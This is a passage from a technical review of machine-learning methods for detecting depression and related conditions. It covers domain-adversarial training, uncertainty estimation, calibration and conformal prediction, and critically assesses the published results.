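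Studies that pooled training data have reported modest results so far. Training on four schizophrenia trials instead of one did not improve predictions for a fifth, and pooling brain scans from 30 cohorts did not produce a model that was useful on unseen cohorts. A more elaborate training method could help in such cases only if the data contain a signal that ordinary training missed.

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on local cases, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. With few cases, researchers often retrain only the last layer. Fine-tuning is the only method in the table that can learn that a signal means something different at the new clinic, because only local diagnoses reveal the difference. The clearest example so far is Pall and Yadav's gain from a few hundred labelled posts.

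Researchers can instead adapt a general model to the subject without using clinical data. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a language model adapted to personal narratives and tested on other datasets. On separately collected accounts of stress and mood, with a questionnaire cut-off of 10, the model's AUC was 0.830, compared with 0.784 for the general model GPT-4.1. On the DAIC-WOZ interviews its AUC was 0.920, but with a cut-off of 5, which counts much milder symptoms as depression.

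### How domain-adversarial training works

Suppose that a hospital has recordings of its patients' voices but no diagnoses to go with them. Domain-adversarial training uses these recordings to learn features that look the same in the old data and the new. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the method, which has three parts:

- A feature network turns each recording into features.
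- A diagnosis classifier predicts the diagnosis from the features. Its loss, L_y, is large when the predictions are wrong.
- A domain classifier predicts from the same features where the recording came from. Its loss is L_d.

Training repeats four steps many times:

1. Pass a diagnosed recording from the old data and an undiagnosed one from the new hospital through the feature network.
2. Calculate L_y for the old recording and L_d for both.
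3. Adjust the diagnosis classifier to reduce L_y, and the domain classifier to reduce L_d.
4. Adjust the feature network to reduce L_y − λ × L_d.

Because of the minus sign, the feature network changes in whatever direction makes the domain classifier worse, as long as this does not cost too much diagnostic accuracy. The number λ sets how much is too much. For a single weight *w* in the feature network and a step size μ, the adjustment is

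new *w* = *w* − μ × (slope of L_y − λ × slope of L_d),

where each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases.

For example, increasing a weight that helps with both tasks might lower L_y at a rate of 0.3 and L_d at a rate of 0.8. With λ at 0.1, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.08 = −0.22, so training increases the weight. With λ at 0.5, the bracket is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, so training reduces the weight, which makes the diagnoses worse. Training with too high a λ therefore removes useful information from the model.

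Ganin and colleagues found a simple way to do this with standard software. They put a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature network and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradients passed back during training. The domain classifier is not needed after training.

A toy example used 300 labelled points arranged in two interlocking half-moons and 300 unlabelled points from the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the domain-adversarial network classified all of them correctly.

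The method can also work without data from the new clinic. The domain classifier then predicts which of several training hospitals a recording came from, in the hope that features that can't be used to identify those hospitals will remain useful at the new clinic.

Domain-adversarial training uses the domain classifier as the adversary and leaves the inputs unchanged. In the usual kind of adversarial training, researchers deliberately alter inputs to cause errors and then train the model on them. Because domain-adversarial training skips this step, there is no reason to expect it to give much protection against someone who doctors a recording.

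### Making a depression model ignore the speaker

Researchers who study depression in speech have mostly treated each speaker as a separate domain. They want the model to learn what depressed people's voices have in common, not what each of the training speakers sounds like. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, also hoped to protect patients' privacy. They trained separate models on DAIC-WOZ and on CONVERGE, a set of interviews with Mandarin-speaking women, using three kinds of input. The scores are F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups:

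| Dataset and input | Ordinary training | Speaker-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, spectrograms | 0.619 | 0.646 |
| DAIC-WOZ, raw audio | 0.646 | 0.660 |
| DAIC-WOZ, features from a pretrained speech network | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| CONVERGE, spectrograms | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| CONVERGE, raw audio | 0.829 | 0.857 |
| CONVERGE, features from a pretrained speech network | 0.912 | 0.915 |

The test speakers were new to the models but came from the same dataset as the training speakers, so the results don't show how the models would perform at another clinic or in another language. The DAIC-WOZ gains are also tiny. Ravi and colleagues call them statistically significant, but the test had 35 people, and one more correct answer would raise the score by about 3 points. They also kept the values of λ that worked best and mention no separate validation set. The CONVERGE results, from 507 test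 speakers, are better evidence of a small gain.

Most of the models retained a lot of information about who was speaking. A measure of how distinct the speakers remained fell by only 3% to 15% in five of the six models. In the sixth, the raw-audio model on CONVERGE, it fell by 75%, and this model also had the largest rise in F1.

Removing all information about the speaker would also remove the information needed for diagnosis. Each speaker in these datasets has a single diagnosis, so if the features looked the same for every speaker, they would look the same for depressed and healthy people, and the diagnosis classifier could only guess. Ravi and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0.000001 and 0.001. *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals* (2023) reports a further gain on DAIC-WOZ from varying the strength of the penalty between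 layers, since some layers may hold more information about the speaker and others more about depression. *DepFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to remove information about what people say as well as who is speaking.

In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026) combined sound and transcripts from 116 Italian interviews. They again tested on new patients from the same dataset. Adding a speaker classifier with a reversed gradient raised accuracy from 90.7% to 93.2% and F1 from 90.9% to 94.2%. The accuracy gain amounts to about three more people classified correctly and was not statistically significant. Both scores may be slightly too high because the team picked the best of 36 combinations of inputs and segment lengths, apparently based on results from the same people.

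Much simpler models do nearly as well on these interviews. Tabaraei and colleagues list an F1 of 92.0% for logistic regression on features from a pretrained speech network, and 93.1% for a majority vote over segments. Two earlier models with a reversed gradient scored 79.2% and 73.0%. The studies may have tested their models differently, but the choice of features evidently matters far more than the adversarial training.

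### When removing the site removes the illness

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that training a model to produce matching features for data from two places can force it into errors when the illness is more common in one of them. The problem with speakers who each have one diagnosis is an extreme case of this.

If the features have exactly the same distribution at two sites, any classifier that uses them flags the same share of people at both. In the German cohorts described earlier, 25% of people in one and 61% in the other were depressed. A model that flags 25% could classify everyone in the first cohort correctly, but would then misclassify at least 36% of the second. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 36 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching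 and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) explains that this minimum combined error rises as the features match more closely, so partial matching does some harm, but less than exact matching.

Matching can increase errors even when prevalence is equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one measurement. At site A it runs from −1 to 0, and everyone above −0.5 is ill. At site B it runs from 1 to 2, and everyone below 1.5 is ill. Half the people are ill at each site, and the rule "ill if between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone correctly. Adding 1 to every value at A and subtracting 1 from every value at B matches the sites, so that both run from 0 to 1, but a value of 0.8 then means illness at A and health at B. Any rule based on the matched value is wrong about each value at exactly one site, so its error rates at the two sites add up to 100%.

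Adler and colleagues' phone data may contain a real example of this, because morning phone use had opposite links to depression in young and older adults. If training removes everything that reveals age from the features, the model can't apply the right link to each age group.

This kind of damage is hard to notice without diagnoses from the new hospital. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues on images of digits. As training went on, accuracy on the new images rose quickly and then fell, while accuracy on the original images kept improving. The fall was more apparent when the two sets differed more in how common each digit was. Researchers can balance the diagnoses within each training site, but not at a new hospital whose prevalence they don't know. The survey calls it an open problem to determine when the label distributions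 can be matched without labels from the new setting.

Blaas and colleagues restored performance in their harsh simulation by giving the model each patient's group as an input. They also trained a model to ignore group membership, which did sometimes better and sometimes worse than an ordinary model as the mix of groups changed. The test favored this model, because they had chosen its settings by its performance across the changed populations.

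Ignoring a characteristic worked better in another simulation, where it was linked to the illness only by coincidence in the training data. The model trained to ignore it held up slightly better on new data than an ordinary one, and Blaas and colleagues prefer this approach for such cases. The microphone is one such characteristic because it doesn't cause depression, whereas age and unemployment may well affect the risk.

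Hospitals differ in both their equipment and their patients. Training a model so that its features don't identify the hospital removes the effect of the equipment, but also any information the features contain about patients' age, income and severity of illness. ComBat may also remove this information if the researchers don't include these characteristics as covariates.

Blaas and colleagues suggest comparing the share of ill people at each age between clinics that have some diagnosed patients. If two clinics have the same shares but different age mixes, age probably belongs among the model's inputs. But the benefit may be small. In their heart recordings, adding age gave slight and inconsistent improvements as the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%.

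### Passing moods and lasting depression

People who are not depressed also write gloomy posts, for instance after failing an exam. Kang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *ALERT*, try to make a model less sensitive to such days. ALERT takes 14 days of a user's posts and estimates the mood of each day on a scale from −1 to 1. It then calculates

stability = 1 − |the day's mood − the average mood over seven days|,

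and gives stable days more weight. A day at −0.8 in a week averaging −0.7 has a stability of 0.9. The same day in a week averaging 0.1 has a stability of 0.1, so it counts for much less.

The adversarial part is a pair of networks used only during training. One uses the user's mood trend to fill in hidden posts, and the other is supposed to learn to tell these reconstructions from real posts. The method has no domain classifier and does not alter the input.

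It's doubtful that the two networks really compete. In epoch *n* (the *n*th pass through the training data), the checking network's loss is its own reconstruction error divided by *n*, minus (1 − 1/*n*) times the other network's error. According to the paper, training minimises the sum of both networks' losses. Most of the opposing term then cancels, leaving

(error of one network + error of the other) / *n*.

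Unless the team's code trains the networks separately, this is an ordinary extra task of reconstructing posts, whose weight falls to a thirtieth of its initial value by the last epoch.

The extra task seems to help. On a Twitter dataset of 11,803 users, ALERT's F1 was 84.9% with both networks and 80.5% without them. The stability weighting, the part most directly aimed at passing moods, added only 0.6 points. ALERT also had the highest F1 on two Reddit datasets, beating the next-best model by 1.2 and 2.1 points. But Kang and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, using 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and did not try the model on an unseen platform.

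### Learning one dataset after another

Hospitals often can't share patient records, so they can't pool them to train a model. Instead, they can pass a model from one hospital to the next, and each can train it further on its own patients' records. The usual problem is catastrophic forgetting, where the model gets worse on patients from earlier hospitals as it adapts to the latest one.

Lifelo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty aware domain incremental learning for cross domain depression detection*, propose a way to limit this. They used transcripts from DAIC-WOZ and three Chinese datasets: CMDC (78 people), MODMA (52) and EATD (102). At each new dataset, the method works as follows:

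1. Keep a copy of the previous feature network, but none of the earlier patients' data.
2. Run every new transcript through both the old and the new feature networks and compare the predictions.
3. Treat transcripts on which the predictions nearly agree as similar to the earlier data. The cut-off for "nearly" is set separately for depressed and healthy people, so that the smaller group isn't overlooked, and the model's uncertainty helps to exclude unreliable predictions.
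4. While training on the new diagnoses, penalise differences between the features of the similar transcripts and those of the rest.

The similar transcripts stand in for the missing patients. In one of four experiments, the researchers trained the model on four datasets in the order shown below, then tested it on all of them. The rival is an earlier method for the same task and was the team's main comparison. The last column gives the F1 score from labelling everyone depressed, assuming the test sets had the same share of depressed people as the full datasets.

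| Dataset | F1, uncertainty method | F1, earlier method | F1, everyone depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 50.5% | 48.9% | 46% |
| CMDC | 49.2% | 47.2% | 50% |
| MODMA | 63.7% | 63.0% | 63% |
| EATD | 66.4% | 65.9% | 31% |

The new method beat the earlier one by 0.4 to 2 points, but on three of the four datasets it did little or no better than labeling everyone as depressed. The exception was the dataset it had just been trained on. Training order also matters a great deal, as F1 on DAIC-WOZ ranged from 47% to 68% across the four experiments.

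None of these tests used an unseen dataset, because the model had trained on data from diagnosed people in all four. Lifelo and colleagues left EATD out of training in one experiment, but they measured whether the model was more uncertain about the unfamiliar transcripts, not whether its diagnoses were correct.

The study doesn't show that sequential learning is better than pooling. Its sequential method easily beat a baseline that supposedly trains on all four datasets together, but that baseline may not actually be pooled. The baseline's F1 on CMDC ranges from 15% to 40% depending on the order of training, and a pooled model has no such order. Elsewhere the paper groups the same baseline with methods that fine-tune on one dataset after another, which would explain the variation. The paper also describes a plain fine-tuning baseline but leaves it out of the main results table.

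Lifelo and colleagues used several domain-adversarial methods to move models from DAIC-WOZ to CMDC. One was DALN, in which the diagnosis classifier doubles as the domain classifier. DALN's F1 was 74.4% on the new dataset, slightly above the uncertainty method's 73.7%, but only 25.9% on the old one, compared with 42.3% for the uncertainty method. That difference would matter to a group of hospitals that shares one model, but in this comparison the uncertainty method's added complexity brought no gain for a clinic that needs a model only for its own patients.

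## How can a model estimate its own uncertainty?

None of these training methods prevents errors on new patients, so it would help if a model's output showed which predictions are doubtful. A single probability doesn't do this. Suppose a model gives two people, Anna and Ben, a 60% probability of depression. Anna has mixed symptoms, and about six in ten people with similar symptoms in the training data were depressed. Ben speaks very slowly because he has Parkinson's disease, and the training data contained nobody like him, so his 60% is little more than a guess.

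Anna's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise or overlap in the data. Training on another thousand people like her would leave her probability at about 60%. Ben's is epistemic, meaning it comes from what the model has not learned. Training on people like him might change his probability to 10% or 95%.

Aleatoric uncertainty depends on what information the model receives. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* explains that only other sources of data or better data collection, such as a more reliable diagnostic test, can reduce it. A clinician who talks to Anna for an hour may well settle the question. But no measurement would remove all the uncertainty. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* (Large, Galletly and colleagues, 2017) argues that much of the uncertainty about suicide is due to chance,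 which limits how far any model can improve.

### Four methods

An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights and gives each patient one probability. That probability can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, but it does not account for the possibility that other weights would have fitted the training data equally well. Three of the four main methods compare the predictions of several plausible networks.

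**Monte Carlo dropout.** Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of their units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are switched back on after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random and repeats the prediction, for example 50 times. The average of the 50 probabilities is the final prediction, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

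To build a **deep ensemble**, researchers train several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights. They average the networks' probabilities and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.

**Bayesian networks.** Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The prediction is an average over all possible sets of weights *w*, in proportion to how plausible the training data make them:

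P(*y*|*x*, data) = ∫ P(*y*|*x*, *w*) × P(*w*|data) d*w*.

Nobody can exactly calculate a large network's average prediction over all plausible values of its weights. A common approximation represents each weight's possible values with a bell curve, and training adjusts the curve's centre and width. To make a prediction, the software draws a value for every weight, calculates the probability, repeats this many times, and averages the results. Dropout and ensembles are rougher approximations of the same average. *Enabling uncertainty estimation in neural networks through weight perturbation* (Ferrante, Boccato and Toschi, 2024) starts from a standard network for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and samples similar networks.

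**Evidential models** need only one network and one calculation per patient. The network outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. For two classes, it can output two positive numbers, *a* for depressed and *b* for not depressed. The average probability of depression is then *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Anna might get *a* = 60 and *b* = 40, which gives 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Ben might get 1.2 and 0.8, which also gives 60% but with a standard deviation of 28 points. However, the network learns to produce these numbers from the training data, so it may give a large total, and therefore too small a standard deviation, for someone unlike anyone in that data.

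Estimating uncertainty with dropout can take 100 times as much computation per prediction, while an ensemble can take five times as much computation to train, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026). This review of 53 papers on EEG, heart recordings and similar signals recommends ensembles combined with recalibration. It also recommends comparing any uncertainty method with an ordinary network, whose probabilities are often fairly good already.

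### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Researchers often measure uncertainty by entropy. For a probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. With several networks, the total uncertainty is the entropy of their average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. An ensemble of five might give these results:

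| | Five probabilities | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.59, 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.001 |
| Ben | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.15, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.461 | 0.510 |

The five networks' predictions for Anna all indicate that the evidence is mixed, while their predictions for Ben are each fairly confident but contradict one another.

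In practice the split is much less reliable. Ben's aleatoric score of 0.461 comes from five networks whose predictions are all guesses, so it doesn't show that his symptoms are mixed. De Jong and colleagues cite experiments in which the two scores rose and fell together, and others in which methods could not estimate epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty was high. They conclude that clinics can't yet use the split to decide, for example, whether to repeat a recording because the uncertainty is aleatoric or ask a clinician because it is epistemic.

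The epistemic score also depends on the method used to estimate it. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared methods on pictures of facial expressions, using essentially the same network each time. The aleatoric estimates mostly followed the true label probabilities, but the epistemic estimates differed considerably between methods, and one method gave zero for every example shown.

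### Calibration error and temperature

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. Researchers group the predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 with 65% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

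ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and it is too high in small samples. With 47 patients spread evenly over five confidence groups between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a network. It divides the log odds of each prediction by a number *T*, the temperature, which researchers choose on validation data. With two classes, a temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a prediction of 90% into 75%. This is the same correction as applying a calibration slope of 1/*T*. It doesn't change the ranking of patients or which side of 50% their predictions are on.

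The correction is only right for patients like those in the validation data. Suppose that, after scaling, 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right. At a new clinic with noisier recordings, only 70% of them might be right, but the formula would still give 90%. The clinic would have to divide the log odds by a further 2.6 to correct this. If the illness is also rarer there, no temperature will fix the predictions, because all the odds need to be lowered and changing the temperature only moves probabilities towards or away from 50%.

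In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions of three language models that sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. The labels came from the forum where each post appeared, not from a diagnosis. The averaged predictions were slightly underconfident, so the researchers used a temperature of 0.89, which lowered the ECE from 0.0063 to 0.0033.

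On 916 posts from another Reddit dataset, the ECE was 0.066 and the model needed a temperature of 1.50. The original correction would have made its overconfidence worse. Choosing a new temperature on 892 labelled posts from the second dataset lowered the ECE to 0.033, close to what chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. Recalibration worked well, but only with labels from the new dataset.

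*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a more extreme case in kidney disease. ECE was 0.000 on the original data after recalibration, but above 0.68 for every model on another group of patients. This was an unusually harsh test, because the second dataset lacked seven of the 24 inputs and the disease was much less common in it. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026), a review, notes that calibration often deteriorates in new settings even when accuracy holds up.

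A clinic with no diagnosed patients may still be able to adjust a model's scores. *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026) uses recordings from a few local healthy people to estimate the typical healthy score and how widely healthy scores vary, then rescales everyone's score. This could correct a shift caused by a different amplifier. But the rescaled scores aren't true probabilities, because healthy people's recordings can't show how common depression is among the clinic's patients.

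### Results from interviews, brain scans and EEG

Wu, Zhang and Woodland (2024), in *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease*, compared all four methods on transcribed speech. For Alzheimer's disease, they used recordings of 156 people describing a picture, half of whom had the disease. The results on the test set, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
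|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.3% | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.9% | 0.229 | 0.207 |
| Bayesian network | 72.1% | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| Ensemble of five | 78.8% | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| Evidential model | 80.0% | 0.163 | 0.137 |

Dropout was no better calibrated than the ordinary network. The evidential model did best, closely followed by the ensemble.

For depression, the team used the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The evidential model again had the best calibration, but its accuracy was only 74.5%, compared with about 70% for labelling everyone as not depressed. Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.312 to 0.217 for the ordinary network and from 0.302 to 0.252 for dropout. The small test set probably explains some, but not all, of the remaining error.

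Wu and colleagues also checked whether confident predictions were more often right. When they kept only predictions with at least 80% confidence, the evidential model's accuracy rose to 83.1% for depression and 92.0% for Alzheimer's disease. They don't report how many people were left, so it's hard to judge how useful this filter would be. They also didn't test the confidence scores on external data, since the test speakers came from the same datasets as the training speakers.

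Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EviDep*, built an evidential model that estimates the severity of depression from audio and video. They sorted its predictions on the test set of AVEC 2014, a collection of 150 recordings, by epistemic uncertainty. The average error was 2.12 points on a 63-point scale in the least uncertain quarter and 7.07 in the most uncertain quarter. This difference is useful, though again it was measured within one dataset. Severity may explain part of it, because people with severe depression are often rarer in such data and harder to score accurately. A model could therefore do fairly well on this comparison by giving high uncertainty to every high score.

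A study of brain scans had a worse result. Pakravan (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*, trained a network on functional connectivity in 74 people with cocaine use disorder and 64 healthy people. Its cross-validation accuracy was 80%, which is probably somewhat too high because Pakravan also used the held-out people to decide when to stop training. Monte Carlo dropout with 200 repetitions gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127. Most wrong predictions had a confidence of 92% to 95%, and the epistemic uncertainty score was low for both right and wrong predictions.

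The paper attributes the underestimated epistemic uncertainty to dropout. Dropout may be the cause, but low epistemic uncertainty isn't necessarily a mistake when a patient's scan looks like a healthy person's. In that case, the probability should have been near 50%, so the model underestimated at least one kind of uncertainty. The details may also rest on very few people. Of the predictions with more than 90% confidence, 87.5% were correct, and the paper singles out two errors, which would be consistent with 14 correct predictions out of 16. Pakravan did not test the uncertainty scores at another site.

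There is little evidence on mental illness from EEG and other biosignals. De Jong and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, of which only one studied depression and one anxiety. The depression study used fuzzy logic, which lets a patient belong partly to several categories, and the review found no systematic evaluation of uncertainty for such systems. The anxiety study used heart recordings, and it used uncertainty to choose between versions of its model rather than to flag patients whose predictions were doubtful. It chose the version that was most uncertain about people's demographic group and least uncertain about their anxiety, which reduced bias but also accuracy.

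Results from epilepsy are more encouraging. *DRU-Mixer* (2026) detects abnormal EEG discharges between seizures, and dropout improved its calibration. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one about 89% of the time. Three uncertainty measures gave about the same figure, so they may contain much the same information. This result was measured on errors in test samples and doesn't show how the scores would behave at another hospital.

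### Do the scores detect unfamiliar patients?

In theory, epistemic uncertainty should be high for anyone unlike the people in the training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) argues that epistemic uncertainty can identify such cases and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. But the methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, and networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction.

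The five networks disagreed about Ben in the example above, but they could have agreed. Suppose all five had learned that slow speech is a sign of depression, with the log odds of depression rising by 0.9 to 1.1 for each standard deviation of slowness. If Ben speaks five standard deviations more slowly than average, the networks give him probabilities of depression from 98.9% to 99.6%. The epistemic score is almost zero, although nobody in the training data spoke like him.

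These scores also can't detect concept shift, in which the correct answer for familiar inputs changes. If a new clinic uses a higher questionnaire cut-off to define depression, its patients' recordings may look just like the training recordings. The networks' predictions will then agree as much as before, but more of them will be wrong.

The best evidence for uncertainty estimates comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), which tested a model on patients from a separate study. Predictions with higher epistemic uncertainty were wrong more often and by larger amounts. This is one of the few checks of uncertainty scores against errors on external data, but it concerns dementia. It also shows only that the scores helped to rank the new patients' predictions by reliability, and a clinic would still need to know what score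 is too high to rely on a prediction.

Other evidence is mixed. In a benchmark described in a review by de Jong and colleagues, ensembles represented the uncertainty caused by adding noise and gaps to biosignals better than dropout did. But the review concludes that nobody has established an effective way to detect distribution shift in biosignals, and that artificial noise may not resemble the changes that happen in clinics. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026), a study of blood-pressure estimation, found that even models trained to output their uncertainty needed checking on external data, and that recalibration generally helped most on the hardest new datasets.

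A good test would apply a depression model to another clinic's patients and check whether uncertainty scores are higher for them than for the original patients, and whether wrong predictions have higher scores than right ones. Lifelo and colleagues tested whether scores were higher for an unfamiliar set of interviews, but not whether they were higher for wrong predictions. For now, a high score is a reason to distrust a prediction, but a low score is not good evidence that the patient resembles the training data.

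### Reducing the uncertainty

Some aleatoric uncertainty comes from the labels. If three of five clinicians judge a patient to be depressed, a majority vote labels the patient as depressed, and training pushes the model's probability towards 100%. Researchers can instead use 0.6 as the target. The usual training loss is then

−0.6 × log *p* − 0.4 × log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. The model learns that people like this patient divide the experts.

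De Jong and colleagues cite work on medical images in which a method that modelled disagreement between raters was more accurate than one trained on majority votes. They also cite a study of heart recordings in which confident errors involved wrong or ambiguous labels. One person, for example, had two heart rhythm disorders but was labelled with only one.

This may matter even more in psychiatry, where labels are less reliable. The survey *Deep learning and machine learning in psychiatry* noted that depression models did worse when the labels were self-reports, and attributed this to aleatoric uncertainty. Most depression datasets have only one questionnaire score per person, so there is no disagreement to model. Researchers can spread a PHQ-8 score of 10 over nearby values, since one point less would put the person below the usual cut-off. But they have to choose how wide the spread should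 be, and spreading the score won't correct a questionnaire that is wrong in the same direction for a whole group of people.

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, especially if researchers collect it where the uncertainty is greatest. In active learning, they train a model on a few labelled cases, calculate its uncertainty on unlabelled ones, have experts label the most uncertain, and retrain. One study in de Jong and colleagues' review reached acceptable performance on heart and EEG recordings with only 20 labelled samples. In another, choosing cases by total uncertainty worked better than by epistemic uncertainty, probably because the model could not properly separate epistemic uncertainty from the rest.

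A clinic using a depression model might offer diagnostic interviews to the patients with the highest uncertainty scores. Some scores will be high only because of a broken microphone, so someone should check the recordings first. The clinic also needs a separate random sample of patients to measure calibration, because the selected patients are not typical.

Combining data types can reduce aleatoric uncertainty if the second type contains information that the first lacks. Liu and colleagues' model makes three severity estimates, one from what the audio and video share, one from the audio alone and one from the video alone. It gives more weight to estimates supported by more evidence and raises the uncertainty when the estimates disagree. For example, if the three estimates were 8, 10 and 18 with equal weight, the combined estimate would be 12, with a wider range than if all three were 12.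 When the team degraded the audio or video features, both uncertainty scores generally rose.

More data types don't always help, however, as Winter and colleagues found when they combined several kinds of brain scan.

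## Can error rates be guaranteed, and when should a clinician take over?

An uncertainty score can rank patients from clear to doubtful, but it doesn't show how often the model will be wrong. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range or set of answers that, under certain conditions, contains the correct answer at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model without retraining. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) credits the idea to Vovk and colleagues.

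### From past errors to an interval

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which sets some patients aside for calibration. Suppose that a model predicts scores on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a questionnaire with totals from 0 to 63, and that a clinic wants intervals that miss the true score for at most 10% of new patients. The steps are:

1. Train the model and leave it fixed from then on.
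2. Apply it to 19 other patients whose true scores are known, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration patients and α is the accepted error rate. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest.
5. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

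This works because a new patient's error, when ranked with the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, provided the new patient is no different from the calibration patients. In 18 of those places, the error is no larger than the one from step 4, so the interval contains the true score. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a worse model gets wider intervals.

Suppose the 18th smallest error is 9 points and the model predicts a score of 22. The interval is then 13 to 31. On the BDI-II, scores up to 13 mean minimal depression, 14 to 19 mild, 20 to 28 moderate, and 29 or more severe, so the interval includes scores from all four levels. It is valid, but a clinician could hardly use it to choose a treatment.

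The clinic could get a narrower interval by accepting more errors, but it has to decide this beforehand. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that choosing the error rate after inspecting the data undermines the guarantee. If clinicians switch to a 70% interval whenever the 90% one looks too wide, nobody knows how often their intervals will miss the true value.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the error in step 2 can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the cut-off is 0.7, the answer includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 85% probability of depression gets the single label "depressed", while a patient with 55% gets both labels, so the result is inconclusive.

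If only 10% of patients are depressed, a model could reach the 90% rate by labelling everyone "not depressed". Researchers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis from the calibration patients who have it. In *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) recommend this variant, called Mondrian conformal prediction, for unbalanced data. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses such cut-offs to classify Parkinsonian disorders.

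### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over patients. If the intervals contain the true score for 95% of one group and 70% of another, and the first group makes up 80% of patients, the average is still 90%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes that no method can guarantee the right rate for each kind of patient. To detect the problem, it proposes training a second model to predict, from patients' characteristics, whose intervals will miss the true score. If that model predicts better than assuming a 10% risk for everyone, the misses are concentrated in certain patients.

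Researchers can calibrate separately for known groups, such as age groups, but each group needs its own calibration patients. At a 10% error rate, a group with fewer than nine calibration patients has no usable interval, because the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can give poor results. With 19 calibration patients, about one sample in 12 produces intervals that contain the true score less than 80% of the time. With 199 patients, the intervals will usually contain it between 86% and 94% of the time. A clinic calibrates once and then uses the result for months, so it needs far more than 19 calibration patients.

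### New people, clinics and years

This assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that reordering them would not change any of the probabilities. The new error is equally likely to take each place in the ranking only if this assumption holds.

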